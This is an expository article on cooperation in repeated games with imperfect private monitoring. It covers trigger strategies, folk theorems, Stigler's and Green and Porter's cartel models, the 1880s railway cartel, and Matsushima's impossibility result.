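# Cooperation in repeated games with imperfect private monitoring

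## Repeated games and what the players can see

In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice again and again, and each can base what he does today on what he has learned about the past. Economists use repeated games as their basic model of long-run relationships, such as cartels, business partnerships and treaties. A player who would gain by cheating once may still cooperate if he expects cheating to make the others stop cooperating. This works only if somebody notices the cheating and the players agree, at least roughly, on when the retaliation begins.

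Both of these are hard under imperfect private monitoring. Each player has only his own unreliable evidence about what the others did, and he does not see theirs. A firm that loses customers may suspect a rival's secret discount, though demand may simply have dipped. A government may suspect a hidden breach of a treaty without knowing what the other side suspects. Promises by states and companies to keep people in control of military and other high-stakes AI systems raise the same difficulty, because outsiders can rarely check who or what made a decision. Kandori (2001), in *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, attributes the subject's mathematical complexity to the lack of common information among the players.

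### The prisoner's dilemma

The stage game is the single interaction that the players repeat. The standard choice is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players decide simultaneously whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1+g and the cooperator gets −l, where g > 0 is the gain from cheating a cooperator and l > 0 is the loss from being cheated.

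The running example sets g = l = 0.5. Each cell gives player 1's payoff first.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

These payoffs are half those of a partnership game that Wolitzky (2024) uses for teaching in *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring*. Halving them doesn't change either player's incentives. Each player earns 0.5 more by defecting, whatever the other does. If they play only once, both defect and get 0, although each would get 1 if they both cooperated.

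### Patience and equilibrium

To compare streams of payoffs over time, the theory gives each player a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, the weight he puts on the next period relative to this one. A stream of payoffs u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on is then worth

(1−δ)(u₁ + δu₂ + δ²u₃ + …).

The factor (1−δ) turns the sum into an average, so earning 1 in every period is worth 1 whatever δ is. With δ = 0.9, a payoff ten periods away is worth about a third as much as the same payoff today. A low δ can mean that the players are impatient or that the relationship may well end soon.

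The game has no known last period, which matters because a fixed final round can rule out cooperation. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, recall the classic result that the only equilibrium of a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed final round is defection throughout. Nobody has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so nothing that happens in the round before can affect it. Players therefore have no reason to cooperate in that round either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

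In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy, his full plan for every situation he might face, is a best reply to the other's. This definition allows empty threats. A player can deter another by threatening a punishment he would never want to carry out, and the threat is never tested because the other player never provokes him. Subgame perfect equilibrium rules this out by requiring the plans to form a Nash equilibrium from every point in the game onward, including points that the plans would never reach.

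When players cannot see everything that has happened, what a player should do next depends on what he thinks has happened. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, therefore made beliefs part of the definition of equilibrium. In a sequential equilibrium, each decision is part of an optimal plan for the rest of the game, given the player's beliefs about how play has gone so far. Kreps and Ramey (1987), in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*, explain that in situations the strategies can produce, players work out these beliefs from the strategies by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence. In situations that the strategies rule out, the beliefs must be limits of those that would follow if every player made every possible move with some tiny probability.

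### The grim trigger

The simplest threat that supports cooperation is the grim trigger, in which a player cooperates until anyone defects, then defects for ever. Suppose for now that both players use this strategy and see each other's past actions exactly.

A player who goes along with it earns 1 in every period, worth 1. A player who defects today earns 1+g today. From tomorrow the other defects for ever, and the best he can do against that is to defect too, for 0. His deviation is worth (1−δ)(1+g). He cooperates if

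1 ≥ (1−δ)(1+g), which rearranges to δ ≥ g/(1+g).

In the running example this is 0.5/1.5, or 1/3. At δ = 0.5 a player who cheats gets 0.75, so cooperation is better; at δ = 0.3 he gets 1.05, so cheating is better. The threat is also credible, because once both players expect defection forever, neither can do better by cooperating alone. The loss l does not enter the calculation because, with exact observation, nobody who follows the strategy ever cooperates against a defector.

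The set of equilibria can change abruptly at the threshold discount factor. Fudenberg and Maskin give a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which this threshold is 1/2. Below it, the only equilibrium is defection in every period. At 1/2, many other equilibria appear, including cooperation under the grim trigger.

### How much patience can sustain

The grim trigger supports full cooperation, but the same kind of threat can support many other outcomes. Results that describe which outcomes such threats can support are called folk theorems, because game theorists knew the first one before anyone published it.

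A pair of payoffs is feasible if the players can reach it by playing the stage game's outcomes in some proportion. It is individually rational if each player gets more than his minimax payoff, the lowest payoff his opponent can force on him when he plays his best response. In the prisoner's dilemma the minimax payoff is 0, because a player can guarantee himself at least 0 by defecting, and his opponent can hold him to 0 by also defecting.

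James Friedman proved the version of the folk theorem that generalises the grim trigger. As Fudenberg and Maskin restate his theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give everyone more than some equilibrium of the one-shot game does, because after a deviation they revert to that equilibrium for good. Fudenberg and Maskin extended the result to all feasible payoffs above the players' minimax levels, which in many games are lower than their one-shot equilibrium payoffs. In their two-player construction, both players respond to a deviation by limiting each other to at most the minimax payoff for a set number of periods. Punishing can also hurt the punisher, so the threat of further punishment gives the players a reason to go through with it. With three or more players, the theorem needs an extra condition that allows the group to reward those who carried out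 the punishment.

In the prisoner's dilemma the minimax payoff and the one-shot equilibrium payoff are both 0, so the two theorems cover the same large set of payoffs. Patient players can sustain (1, 1), but they can also sustain a lopsided arrangement in which both cooperate in three periods out of five and player 2 cooperates while player 1 defects in the other two. That gives player 1 an average of about 1.2 and player 2 about 0.4, which player 2 accepts because the alternative is 0. Permanent defection is also an equilibrium.

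A folk theorem therefore describes what is possible, but does not predict whether people will cooperate or on what terms. Experiments do give the theory some support. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) pooled data from laboratory prisoner's dilemmas and found that cooperation is more likely to arise where an equilibrium can support it.

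### Three kinds of monitoring

So far both players have seen everything. Theorists distinguish three cases by what each player learns at the end of a period.

Under perfect monitoring, players see past actions exactly. Two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road, each with its price on a sign, come close to this.

Under public monitoring, all players see the same noisy signal of one another's actions, but not the actions themselves. For example, two partners who run a shop in separate shifts do not see each other work, but both see the same monthly takings. Low takings may mean that one of them slacked or that rain kept customers away.

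Under private monitoring, each player sees a noisy signal that the others do not see. Kandori's examples include the exchange of goods of uncertain quality. For instance, two traders might swap sealed crates of fruit every month. Each opens his crate at home and sometimes finds rotten fruit. It may have spoiled in transit, or the other trader may have packed it badly, and neither knows what the other found. The subject grew from the case of firms that suspect their rivals of secret price cuts but know only their own sales.

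These models assume that a player learns nothing from his payoffs about the other player's action beyond what he learns from his signal. The usual justification, which Wolitzky spells out, is that the numbers in the payoff table are averages, and what a player actually receives in a period depends only on his own action and his signal.

### What a shared signal makes possible

Noise can lower payoffs even when everyone sees the same thing. Suppose the shop has a good month with probability 0.9 if both partners work and 0.5 if exactly one of them slacks, and keep the payoffs of the running example. If the partners play the grim trigger and treat any bad month as a defection, the threat deters slacking once δ is above about 0.59. But a bad month eventually comes even when both work, and then cooperation ends for good. The arrangement is worth 0.53 to each partner at δ = 0.9, but only 0.09 at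 δ = 0.99, because more patient partners put more weight on the months after cooperation ends.

They can do better by forgiving. After a bad month they toss a weighted coin that both can see, and stop cooperating only if it comes up the wrong way. Wolitzky works out the best such scheme. Write p for the chance of a good month when both work and q for the chance when one slacks. In the payoffs of the running example, each partner can then get at most

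1 − 0.5(1−p)/(p−q),

which is 0.875 here. At δ = 0.9 the partners reach it by forgiving about 84 per cent of bad months. The discount factor does not appear in the formula. Once the partners are patient enough for the threat to work at all, further patience lets them punish less often, but each punishment costs them correspondingly more.

The remaining loss arises because a bad month is equally bad news about both partners, so the only available response hurts both. If the shop kept a separate record for each partner's shifts, a bad record for partner 1 could lead to a spell in which he works while partner 2 takes it easy. That punishes partner 1 and compensates partner 2, so most of the value stays within the partnership.

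Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994) generalized this in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*. With public signals, sufficiently patient players can again sustain any feasible, individually rational payoffs under certain conditions. The main condition is that, for any two players, there is a pattern of play from which no deviation by one produces the same probabilities of public outcomes as a deviation by the other. The signal can be very noisy as long as it identifies the right person on average. Separate records meet this condition, but a single good-or-bad figure for the whole shop does not.

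The proof rests on a feature that perfect and public monitoring share. Suppose every player's actions depend only on the public signals so far. Each partner still knows privately whether he slacked last month, but this doesn't help him decide what to do next, because the other's future behaviour depends only on the takings. Both partners therefore start each month from the same public record, and what they do from then on must itself be an equilibrium of the whole repeated game. Game theorists call such an arrangement a perfect public equilibrium.

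This lets an analyst study an endless game one period at a time. Wolitzky credits the method to Dilip Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti. Any equilibrium payoff is a weighted average of a payoff today, with weight 1−δ, and a promised payoff from tomorrow on, with weight δ. The promise depends on today's signal and must itself be an equilibrium payoff. In the shop, the partners need only two such promises, 0.875 and 0. They keep the promise of 0 by defecting for ever. They keep the promise of 0.875 by working today, after which the takings and the coin determine whether the next promise is 0.875 or 0.

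### What private signals take away

The traders exchanging crates of fruit have no public record. Suppose they too agree to a trigger strategy, and in March trader A finds rotten fruit. The agreement requires him to send bad fruit in April. But trader B, whose own March crate was fine, doesn't know that A's was rotten. When B opens a rotten crate in April, he can't tell whether A is punishing him, has started to cheat, or packed good fruit that spoiled on the way. A, in March, can't tell whether B cheated and expects punishment, is innocent and suspects nothing, or also found rotten fruit by chance and is about to start a punishment himself.

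The traders lack common knowledge of when punishment should begin. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Unlike the shop's takings, the contents of a crate are not common knowledge. *Coordination Failure in Repeated Games with Almost-Public Monitoring* (Mailath and Morris, 2005) describes the difference between public and private monitoring in terms of states. Under public monitoring the players share one state, such as "cooperating" or "punishing", and change states together. Under private monitoring each player has his own state and must estimate the other's to judge whether his next move is sensible. That estimate depends on everything he has seen and done since the start.

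Without a public record, the period-by-period method no longer works. Wolitzky (2024) explains in *Topics in Repeated Games* that players with different information also hold different beliefs, so the plans they follow from some date onward need not be best replies to each other, even if their strategies for the whole game form an equilibrium. No broad class of equilibria replaces those built on a public record.

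The severity of this problem depends on how the players' signals relate to each other. In the simplest version, each player gets one of two signals about the other, "cooperated" or "defected", and the signal is wrong with probability ε, the error rate. At ε = 0 monitoring is perfect, and at ε = 1/2 the signal carries no information. But ε describes each player's signal separately, so two situations with the same ε can differ completely in what one player's signal reveals about the other's.

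Signals are conditionally independent if, given the players' actions, one player's signal gives no information about the other's. For example, two crates that travel by separate roads spoil independently. Monitoring is almost public if the signals are so strongly correlated that each player can nearly always tell what the other saw. Mailath and Morris define it as monitoring that is close to that of a game with a public signal, as when two partners read the same ledger and one very occasionally misreads it. The table shows an example of each, for a period in which both players cooperated and ε is 0.1.

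| What the signals report | Conditionally independent | Almost public |
|---|---|---|
| "Cooperated" to both players | 0.81 | 0.895 |
| "Defected" to player 1 only | 0.09 | 0.005 |
| "Defected" to player 2 only | 0.09 | 0.005 |
| "Defected" to both players | 0.01 | 0.095 |

In both columns each player gets a false alarm one time in ten. In the almost-public column, a player with a false alarm can be 95 per cent sure that the other has one too, so the two can start a punishment at about the same time. In the conditionally independent column, the chance that the other has one too is only 10 per cent, the same as before he saw his own signal. More accurate signals do not solve this problem. If ε falls to 0.01 and the signals stay independent, false alarms become rare, but a player who gets one can be 99 per cent sure that the other has not. Independent signals of this kind cause problems for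 the ordinary trigger strategy.

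## Secret price cutting among rival firms

Economists began studying noisy evidence about rivals through their work on cartels. Firms that sell the same product can raise their joint profits by agreeing on a high price, but each can then earn even more by secretly selling below it. In *A Theory of Oligopoly*, Stigler (1964) treated the policing of such agreements as a problem of information. He argued that whether collusion holds or collapses in an oligopoly, a market with few sellers, depends on how easily the firms can detect secret price cuts.

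### What a firm can learn from its customers

Firms can make secret price cuts pointless by assigning each customer to one seller, or by fixing market shares, inspecting one another's output and making any firm that sells too much compensate the rest. Both methods leave traces that antitrust authorities can find, so Stigler concentrated on firms that agree on a price and then watch for breaches.

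Rivals will usually hear about discounts to small customers, because a firm has to offer many such discounts to gain much. If a rival has a 1 per cent chance of hearing about any one discount, its chance of hearing about at least one out of n is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This is 63 per cent for 100 discounts and almost 100 per cent for 1,000.

Colluding firms find it harder to police price cuts to large customers. A single discount can bring in a lot of business, and buyers learn to keep quiet if sellers withdraw the offer whenever they talk. Buyers also invent offers from other sellers to get a better price, so rumours of discounts are poor evidence. Stigler predicted that collusion would work better against governments that open sealed bids in public, since rivals can see the prices.

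In most markets, a firm has to infer cheating from its own sales. A successful secret discount draws customers away from rivals, so the firm checks whether it has lost more customers than usual and whether one rival gained an unusually large share of them. But customers also leave for other reasons. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares the problem to spotting an unfair die. A player who expects to lose about 15 rounds in 50 may blame 20 losses on bad luck, but 400 losses in 1,000, the same rate, are much harder to attribute to luck.

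### How much a cheat can get away with

Stigler worked out how much business a price cutter could take before his rivals became suspicious. Suppose there are ten equal sellers and 100 equal buyers, and each buyer stays with his usual seller with probability 0.9. Each seller has ten regular customers and expects to lose one per round of purchases. The standard deviation of the number lost is √(10 × 0.9 × 0.1), or about 0.95.

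Under Stigler's rule, a firm suspects a rival when the firm loses at least one standard deviation more customers than expected, here 1.95 instead of 1, and the rival gains at least one standard deviation more than his share of them. Split among nine rivals, 1.95 customers come to 0.22 each, with a standard deviation of 0.44, so a rival comes under suspicion at about 0.66. An honest rival gains 0.11 on average. A cheat can therefore take about 0.54 of a customer more than that from each rival unnoticed, which is 5.4 per cent of a firm's normal sales. The arithmetic is rough for such small numbers, but Stigler was mainly interested in how the result changes from one market to another.

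The table gives his results for 100 buyers who stay with probability 0.9. The last column multiplies the gain from one rival by the number of rivals.

| Number of sellers | Undetected gain from each rival (% of normal sales) | From all rivals together (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 | 4 |
| 3 | 6.0 | 12 |
| 5 | 5.6 | 22 |
| 10 | 5.4 | 49 |
| 20 | 5.5 | 105 |

Once a market has three or more sellers, the amount a firm gains from each rival by secretly cutting its price hardly changes as more sellers join. Its total gain therefore grows with the number of rivals, which makes large cartels hard to police.

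Secret price cuts are easier to detect when there are more buyers, because chance changes in sales tend to cancel out. With ten sellers and 400 buyers, a firm that cuts its price undetected can take only 2.4 per cent of each rival's sales. This gain is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of buyers.

Customer turnover makes policing harder. If buyers stay with probability 0.7 instead of 0.9, the 5.4 per cent rises to 8.2 per cent. New customers are a particular problem because they have no usual seller who would notice losing them. In the market with ten sellers and 100 established buyers, a cheat can win new customers worth about 6 per cent of his sales when one new buyer arrives for every hundred old ones. This rises to about 17 per cent when one arrives for every ten, even if his rivals pool their information. Stigler therefore expected collusion to be weak in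 construction, where the large buyers change constantly, unless customers hold open bidding.

Firms can limit how many established customers they lose to a secret price cutter by pooling their sales figures. If the nine honest firms in a group of ten do this, the most that the tenth can take from them falls from about half of its normal sales to about 29 per cent. Some cartels exchange sales reports, but Stigler pointed out that the cheat may be one of the firms reporting.

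In his data on American steel in 1939, products whose prices varied more from buyer to buyer also sold at larger average discounts from the list price, as he expected if poor information encourages price cutting. He also wrote that discounts were larger where the industry was more concentrated, but this is probably a slip, because his figures mostly show the opposite, which fits his theory better. He called the evidence "fairly favorable" to the theory but not strong support.

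Stigler had much less to say about what happens after a firm becomes suspicious. He expected rivals to match any price cut they discovered, which would remove the reason for making it. But he put the chance that a firm wrongly suspects a given honest rival at about 10 per cent per round. With ten honest firms each watching the other nine, that would produce about nine false suspicions per round. The agreement would not last long if every suspicion set off a price cut, but ignoring them all would leave nothing to deter cheating.

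### A trigger price

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, worked out a full equilibrium in which firms respond to signs of cheating even though these may be false alarms. To do so, they changed what the firms observe. Each firm privately chooses its output, and all the firms sell an identical product at one market price, which depends on their total output and on random demand. Everyone sees the price, but nobody sees demand or the other firms' output, so a low price may mean that demand was weak or that some firm produced too much.

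The firms agree on a restricted output and a trigger price. They keep to the restricted output as long as the market price stays at or above the trigger. If the price falls below it, they enter a price war, in which they all raise their output to the Cournot level for T − 1 periods, whatever the price does in the meantime. They then return to the restricted output. At the Cournot level, each firm's output is its best reply to the output of the others, so the price war corresponds to mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma.

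Write π for a firm's profit per period when all the firms restrict output, π_C for its lower profit during a price war, and F for the probability that the price falls below the trigger when nobody cheats. The agreement is then worth

V = π + δ(1−F)V + F[(δ + … + δ^(T−1))π_C + δ^T V].

The firm earns π today. With probability 1−F the agreement continues tomorrow. With probability F the firm earns π_C for T − 1 periods first. Solving for V gives

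V = π_C/(1−δ) + (π−π_C)/(1−δ+(δ−δ^T)F).

The first term is what the firm would earn if it never colluded. The second is the extra profit from collusion, which shrinks as price wars become longer or more frequent.

A firm that produces slightly more than agreed earns more today but makes a price war more likely. Let π′ be the extra profit from a small increase in output and F′ the resulting increase in the probability of a war. The firm has no reason to change its output if

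π′ = F′ × (δ−δ^T)(π−π_C)/(1−δ+(δ−δ^T)F).

The fraction on the right is the firm's loss from a price war. Today's gain from producing a little more must equal that loss multiplied by the increase in the probability of a war.

The running example shows how long a war has to last. Let two firms cooperate by restricting output and defect by producing the Cournot amount. Suppose the price falls below the trigger with probability 0.1 if both cooperate and 0.5 if one defects, the same probabilities as for a bad month in the shop. Because each firm now has only two choices, the condition becomes an inequality:

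g ≤ (0.5−0.1)(δ−δ^T)/(1−δ+0.1(δ−δ^T)).

The gain from cheating, g, is 0.5. At δ = 0.9, a one-period price war makes the right-hand side 0.33, which is too small to deter cheating, but a two-period war makes it 0.58, which is enough. The agreement is then worth about 0.85 per period to each firm, well above the 0.53 that the grim trigger gives with the same signal and just below the maximum of 0.875. Although neither firm ever cheats, they spend one period in six in a price war.

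In the full model, firms can also adjust how much they restrict output. Green and Porter note that under the best agreement, firms generally produce more than the monopoly output, the level that would maximise joint profits if cheating were impossible. They give up some profit while they cooperate, but need fewer or shorter price wars to deter cheating.

### Why honest firms fight price wars

In this equilibrium, no firm produces more than agreed. Each firm knows the others' costs and can work out that cheating would be unprofitable for them. When the price falls below the trigger, all the firms know that demand was weak, but they still start a price war.

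Green and Porter explain why firms start a price war after a low price even when they believe that no one has cheated. In equilibrium firms always believe this, so if the belief led them to ignore low prices, they would ignore every one. A firm could then produce more without risking a war, and restricting output would no longer be worthwhile. Once a war has begun, no firm wants to produce less than the Cournot amount, since that amount is its best reply to the others' output.

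This argument applies to firms that act separately. It does not explain why they couldn't meet after a fall in price, agree that nobody was to blame and end the price war. If they expected to do that every time, the threat would again be empty, so the equilibrium holds only if the firms cannot or will not renegotiate.

The whole group suffers because the price does not show which firm cheated. Green and Porter also assume that firms choose only their output and sell in a single market, so a group of firms cannot punish one member and spare the rest.

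Green and Porter's model also changed how economists interpret price wars, because in the model repeated price wars are part of how a successful cartel works. Previously, a sudden collapse in prices followed by a recovery had looked like a failed cartel, or like established firms trying to drive out a newcomer, and some people had concluded that competition authorities could leave such industries alone.

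### The railway cartel of the 1880s

Green and Porter thought that American rail freight in the 1880s fitted their assumptions well. In *A Study of Cartel Stability* (1983), Porter tested the theory on the Joint Executive Committee, a cartel of railways that carried grain from Chicago to the East Coast. Such cartels were legal in the United States until 1887.

Glenn Ellison, an economist who later reworked Porter's data, described the cartel in a 2022 lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its manager, Albert Fink, announced an official rate each week and hired people to count the cars of grain leaving Chicago. Each car was marked with its railway's name, so Fink knew how much grain each member was carrying, but he could not see whether a railway had secretly given a grain shipper a discount.

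Porter had 328 weeks of data, from 1880 to 1886, on total grain shipments, the official rate, whether the Great Lakes were open to ships, and whether the trade press was reporting a price war. Ships took business from the railways until the lakes froze each winter.

He estimated demand and pricing together. In his demand equation, shipments depend on the rate and on whether the lakes are open. In his pricing equation, the rate depends on shipments and is higher by a fixed proportion in weeks of collusion. He could separate the two relationships because opening the lakes changes demand without changing how the railways set rates for a given volume, and a price war changes rates without directly changing how much grain people want to ship.

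Porter first identified the price wars from the press reports. He then used switching regression, which treats the state of the cartel as unknown and finds the division into collusive and price-war weeks that best fits the data.

When press reports were used to classify the weeks, rates were about 46 per cent higher in collusive weeks than in price wars. Switching regression put the difference at about 72 per cent, with rates averaging roughly 28 cents per hundred pounds of grain in collusive weeks and 16 in price wars. It explained 86 per cent of the variation, compared with 32 per cent using the press reports, and classified about 28 per cent of the weeks as price wars. Porter firmly rejected the hypothesis that the railways had followed a single pricing rule throughout. In one case the rate fell from 35 cents to 16 within a week, which is hard to explain by a change in costs.

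These results show that the cartel moved between high and low prices, but not why. Porter's statistical method treated each week's state as a separate random draw, so it could not show whether a price war tended to last or whether suspicious sales had set it off. Ellison (1994) examined both questions.

Ellison let the cartel's state each week depend on its state the week before. By the estimates he gave in the lecture, a week of collusion was followed by another about 97 per cent of the time, and a price war had about a 7 per cent chance of ending in any given week. Wars therefore lasted about 14 weeks on average, with about 38 weeks of collusion between them. The trigger-price model predicts long, unbroken wars like these.

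The two papers differ on how successful the cartel was outside price wars. Porter estimated that a 1 per cent increase in the rate reduced shipments by only 0.8 per cent. If so, the railways could have increased their revenue, and carried less grain, by charging more, so it is puzzling that they did not. Ellison allowed for the similarity of demand from one week to the next and estimated a reduction of 1.8 per cent. On that estimate, and assuming that rates fell to cost during price wars, collusive rates were close to the monopoly level.

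The evidence on what started the wars was weaker. Ellison tested for signs of cheating, such as an unusually large market share for one railway or unexpectedly high total shipments. Both seemed to make a price war more likely, but the results were only marginally significant. The estimated effects were also too small to deter cheating, since a railway that cheated could gain perhaps 10 per cent in market share while raising the chance of a war by only a few percentage points.

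Ellison offered two explanations. Fink may have been too slow to start price wars, so that the railways did cheat, or he may have reacted to evidence that is missing from the data. Ellison also found periods of suspiciously high demand, which suggest secret discounts. Such discounts would contradict Green and Porter's prediction that nobody cheats. The 8 to 11 price wars in the data are too few to settle the matter, and the recorded rates are the official ones, which would not show secret discounts. Ellison concluded that his estimates gave "some support" to Green and Porter over a rival theory by Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner. In that theory, high demand makes cheating more tempting and so limits how high a cartel can keep its prices.

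Other economists have proposed causes for the cartel's breakdowns that have little to do with noisy evidence. Lobato and Walsh, in *Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886*, emphasise that the railways knew the lakes would reopen and take away business. In their simplified model, the cartel cannot keep profits at the joint maximum in the period before the reopening. *The JEC Revisited* considers the railways' large debts. The express-delivery cartel of the same period, whose members were all creditors, had no breakdowns. The case for two pricing regimes is therefore much stronger than the case that a trigger like Green and Porter's caused the switches between them.

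### From a public price to private sales

In Green and Porter's model, firms can start and end a price war together because they all see the same price. Green and Porter list a common variable among the model's conditions because firms need one to know whether they are meant to be colluding or fighting. Green and Porter add that a model in which each firm watched its own market share would be closer to Stigler's.

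Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) contrast Green and Porter's model, where output is private and the price is public, with Stigler's, which they read as describing a market with private prices and public quantities. That reading fits the railway cartel, where Fink's car counts could serve as a shared record of each member's sales. Firms with such a record could agree on a trigger based on market shares. But Stigler's calculations begin with what one firm learns from its own customers, and he treats pooling that information as a further step, without which the evidence of cheating is private.

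The trigger price then has no direct counterpart. Suppose one of the ten sellers loses three regular customers in one round, while the other nine notice nothing unusual. If it cuts its price in response, its rivals will not be able to tell whether they are being punished.

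## Why the ordinary threat fails when signals are private

A seller that blames bad luck for its lost customers would rather not punish its rivals by cutting its price, because they may mistake the cut for cheating. But if every seller reasons this way, nobody punishes cheating.

### A game with two periods

Wolitzky illustrates the problem with an example from a textbook by George Mailath and Larry Samuelson. Two players meet twice. In the first period they play a prisoner's dilemma with double the payoffs of the running example. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets −1. In the second period each player chooses G (good) or B (bad).

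| | Player 2 plays G | Player 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays G** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 plays B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The second period represents the rest of a long relationship, which can go well or badly, and in which both players lose if their actions don't match. A player who expects the other to play B with probability b gets an expected payoff of 3(1−b) from G and b from B, so B is the better choice only if b is above 3/4.

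Suppose first that the players see each other's actions exactly. They agree to cooperate and then play G if both cooperated, or B otherwise. A player who cooperates gets 2 + 3 = 5, and one who defects gets 3 + 1 = 4, so both cooperate. The threat is credible because after a defection each player expects the other to play B.

Now suppose each player sees only a private signal of the other's action, "cooperated" or "defected". Each signal is right 95 per cent of the time, and the two signals are independent. The players agree to cooperate first, then to play G after seeing "cooperated" and B after seeing "defected".

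Player 1 cooperates and sees "defected". He expected player 2 to keep to the agreement, so he concludes that the signal is wrong. Since player 1 did cooperate, player 2 has probably seen "cooperated" and so will play G with probability 0.95. Player 1 expects 3 × 0.95 = 2.85 from G and 0.05 from B, so he ignores the signal and plays G.

Player 2 can work out in advance that player 1 will play G whatever he sees, so player 2 can defect in the first period and still get 3 in the second, for a total of 6 instead of 5. Player 1 can do the same, so the agreement fails in the first period.

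### Why better signals do not help

Wolitzky proves that if the signals in this game are independent and have any chance of being wrong, both players defect in the first period of every strict equilibrium. An equilibrium is strict if each player has a single best choice at every point that play can reach.

In a strict equilibrium neither player randomises, so each knows what the other will do in the first period and learns nothing new about it from his signal. Because the signals are independent, he also learns nothing about what the other player saw. He therefore expects the same behaviour from the other in the second period whichever signal he gets. He has only one best reply to that behaviour, so he makes the same choice after both signals. Since first-period actions then have no effect on how either player is treated later, both do best to defect.

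The players can still settle on G or B for the second period, but they cannot make the choice depend on the signals.

The threat therefore works under perfect monitoring but fails under almost perfect monitoring. When signals are never wrong, a player who sees "defected" knows that the other player defected. But if they are wrong even one time in a million, he concludes that the signal is wrong, because in equilibrium the other player never defects deliberately.

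### Matsushima's theorem

In *On the theory of repeated games with private information* (1991), Matsushima found the same problem in an infinitely repeated game. In his example, the only reasonable equilibrium without randomisation repeats the one-shot equilibrium, even though each player can monitor the others almost perfectly. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players therefore defect in every period.

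The general version that Wolitzky presents has five assumptions:

- The stage game has a single equilibrium, and it does not involve randomisation. Without this, players could still move between different one-shot equilibria on a timetable fixed in advance.
- The signals are conditionally independent.
- Every signal is possible after every combination of actions, a condition known as full support. A bad signal therefore never proves that anyone cheated.
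- The players use pure strategies, which means they never randomise. Each then knows what the others are supposed to do in the first period.
- The players ignore irrelevant information. If two histories lead a player to the same beliefs about what the others have seen and done, he behaves the same way after both.

The proof repeats the two-period argument. First-period signals carry no relevant information, so no player responds to them, and every player chooses the first-period action with the highest immediate payoff. The same reasoning then applies to the second period and to every later one.

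The last assumption replaces strictness. It matters when a player is indifferent between cooperating and defecting, because he could then let a meaningless signal decide without lowering his payoff. Wolitzky gives a reason to doubt that he would. If the player's tastes varied slightly from day to day, he would choose whichever action he slightly preferred that day. One group of equilibria nevertheless depends on dropping this assumption, using strategies that make each player's beliefs irrelevant. The other ways of restoring cooperation drop full support, independence or pure strategies.

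### Signals that can prove cheating

*Efficient Collusion with Private Monitoring* (Kosenok 2005) studies two firms whose signals do not have full support. Each firm privately chooses its output and sells at its own price, which is 1 minus total output, plus or minus a random shock. The shocks are independent across firms and never exceed r in size. The firms have no costs, so each earns 1/8 if both produce the cartel output of 1/4, and 1/9 if both produce the Cournot output of 1/3.

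If both firms produce 1/4, each firm's price must lie within r of 1/2. A firm that sees a price below this range knows that the other firm produced too much, and permanently raises its own output to 1/3. If r is small enough, this is certain to push the other firm's price below the range too, so that firm learns that its cheating has been noticed and also switches to 1/3. One firm starts the punishment a period after the other, but the uncertainty is brief.

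A firm that cheats only slightly may escape notice, and for one period it does not know whether it was noticed. Kosenok therefore had to modify the grim trigger strategy. In the modified version, a firm that has deviated slightly returns to the cartel output if it was unlikely to have been caught. Otherwise, it raises its output because it expects punishment.

With evenly spread shocks, the strategy supports full cooperation for any discount factor of at least 9/17, the same threshold as with perfect monitoring, if r is at most 1/48. Prices then vary by about 4 per cent around 1/2. Honest firms never see a price outside the range, so there are no false alarms.

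This strategy works only because the shocks have a sharp limit. If shocks become vanishingly rare near the limit, a firm that produces slightly too much is almost never caught, so the strategy fails. Kosenok argues that this is less of a problem in practice, because firms change output in whole units and cannot cheat by an arbitrarily small amount.

### Correlated signals and short memories

The two-period threat also works if the players tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the error rate is still 5 per cent, but when both cooperate, both get a false alarm 4.5 per cent of the time and each gets one alone 0.5 per cent of the time. A player who sees "defected" is then 90 per cent sure that the other saw it too. He expects 0.9 from playing B and only 0.3 from playing G, so he carries out the threat.

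The agreement is then worth 4.88 to each player. A defector gets 3 in the first period and can expect at most 1.1 in the second, because the other player sees "defected" 95 per cent of the time. He would do better to cooperate, even though both players know that if they keep to the agreement, any punishment follows a false alarm.

Bhaskar and Obara (2000), in *Belief-Based Equilibria in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Private Monitoring*, worked out how much correlation the grim trigger needs in the repeated game. Write s for the probability that one particular player alone gets a wrong signal, and b for the probability that both do. For suitable discount factors, both players can start with the grim trigger for certain if

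s² < b(1 − 3s − 2b).

The earlier table of signals with a 10 per cent error rate gives an example of each case. For almost-public signals, s is 0.005 and b is 0.095, so the left side is 0.000025, the right side is about 0.076, and the condition holds easily. For independent signals, s is 0.09 and b is 0.01, so the left side is 0.0081, the right side is 0.0071, and the condition fails. Bhaskar and Obara note that it always fails for independent signals.

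Some agreements rely on a shared signal, such as a ledger that two partners both read. Under a grim trigger, a single bad entry ends cooperation for ever. Mailath and Morris (2002), in *Repeated games with almost-public monitoring*, found that this strategy often fails when signals are private, even if they are extremely close to a public one. If one partner misreads an entry, the strategy requires him to start punishing while the other goes on cooperating, and no later entry will restart cooperation.

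A rule with bounded recall avoids this. Under such a rule, a player's action depends only on the most recent signals, up to a fixed number. If the partners look only at the last three months of the ledger, a misreading stops mattering after three months. If there is a 1 per cent chance that they read any given month differently, each can be about 97 per cent sure that they agree on all three.

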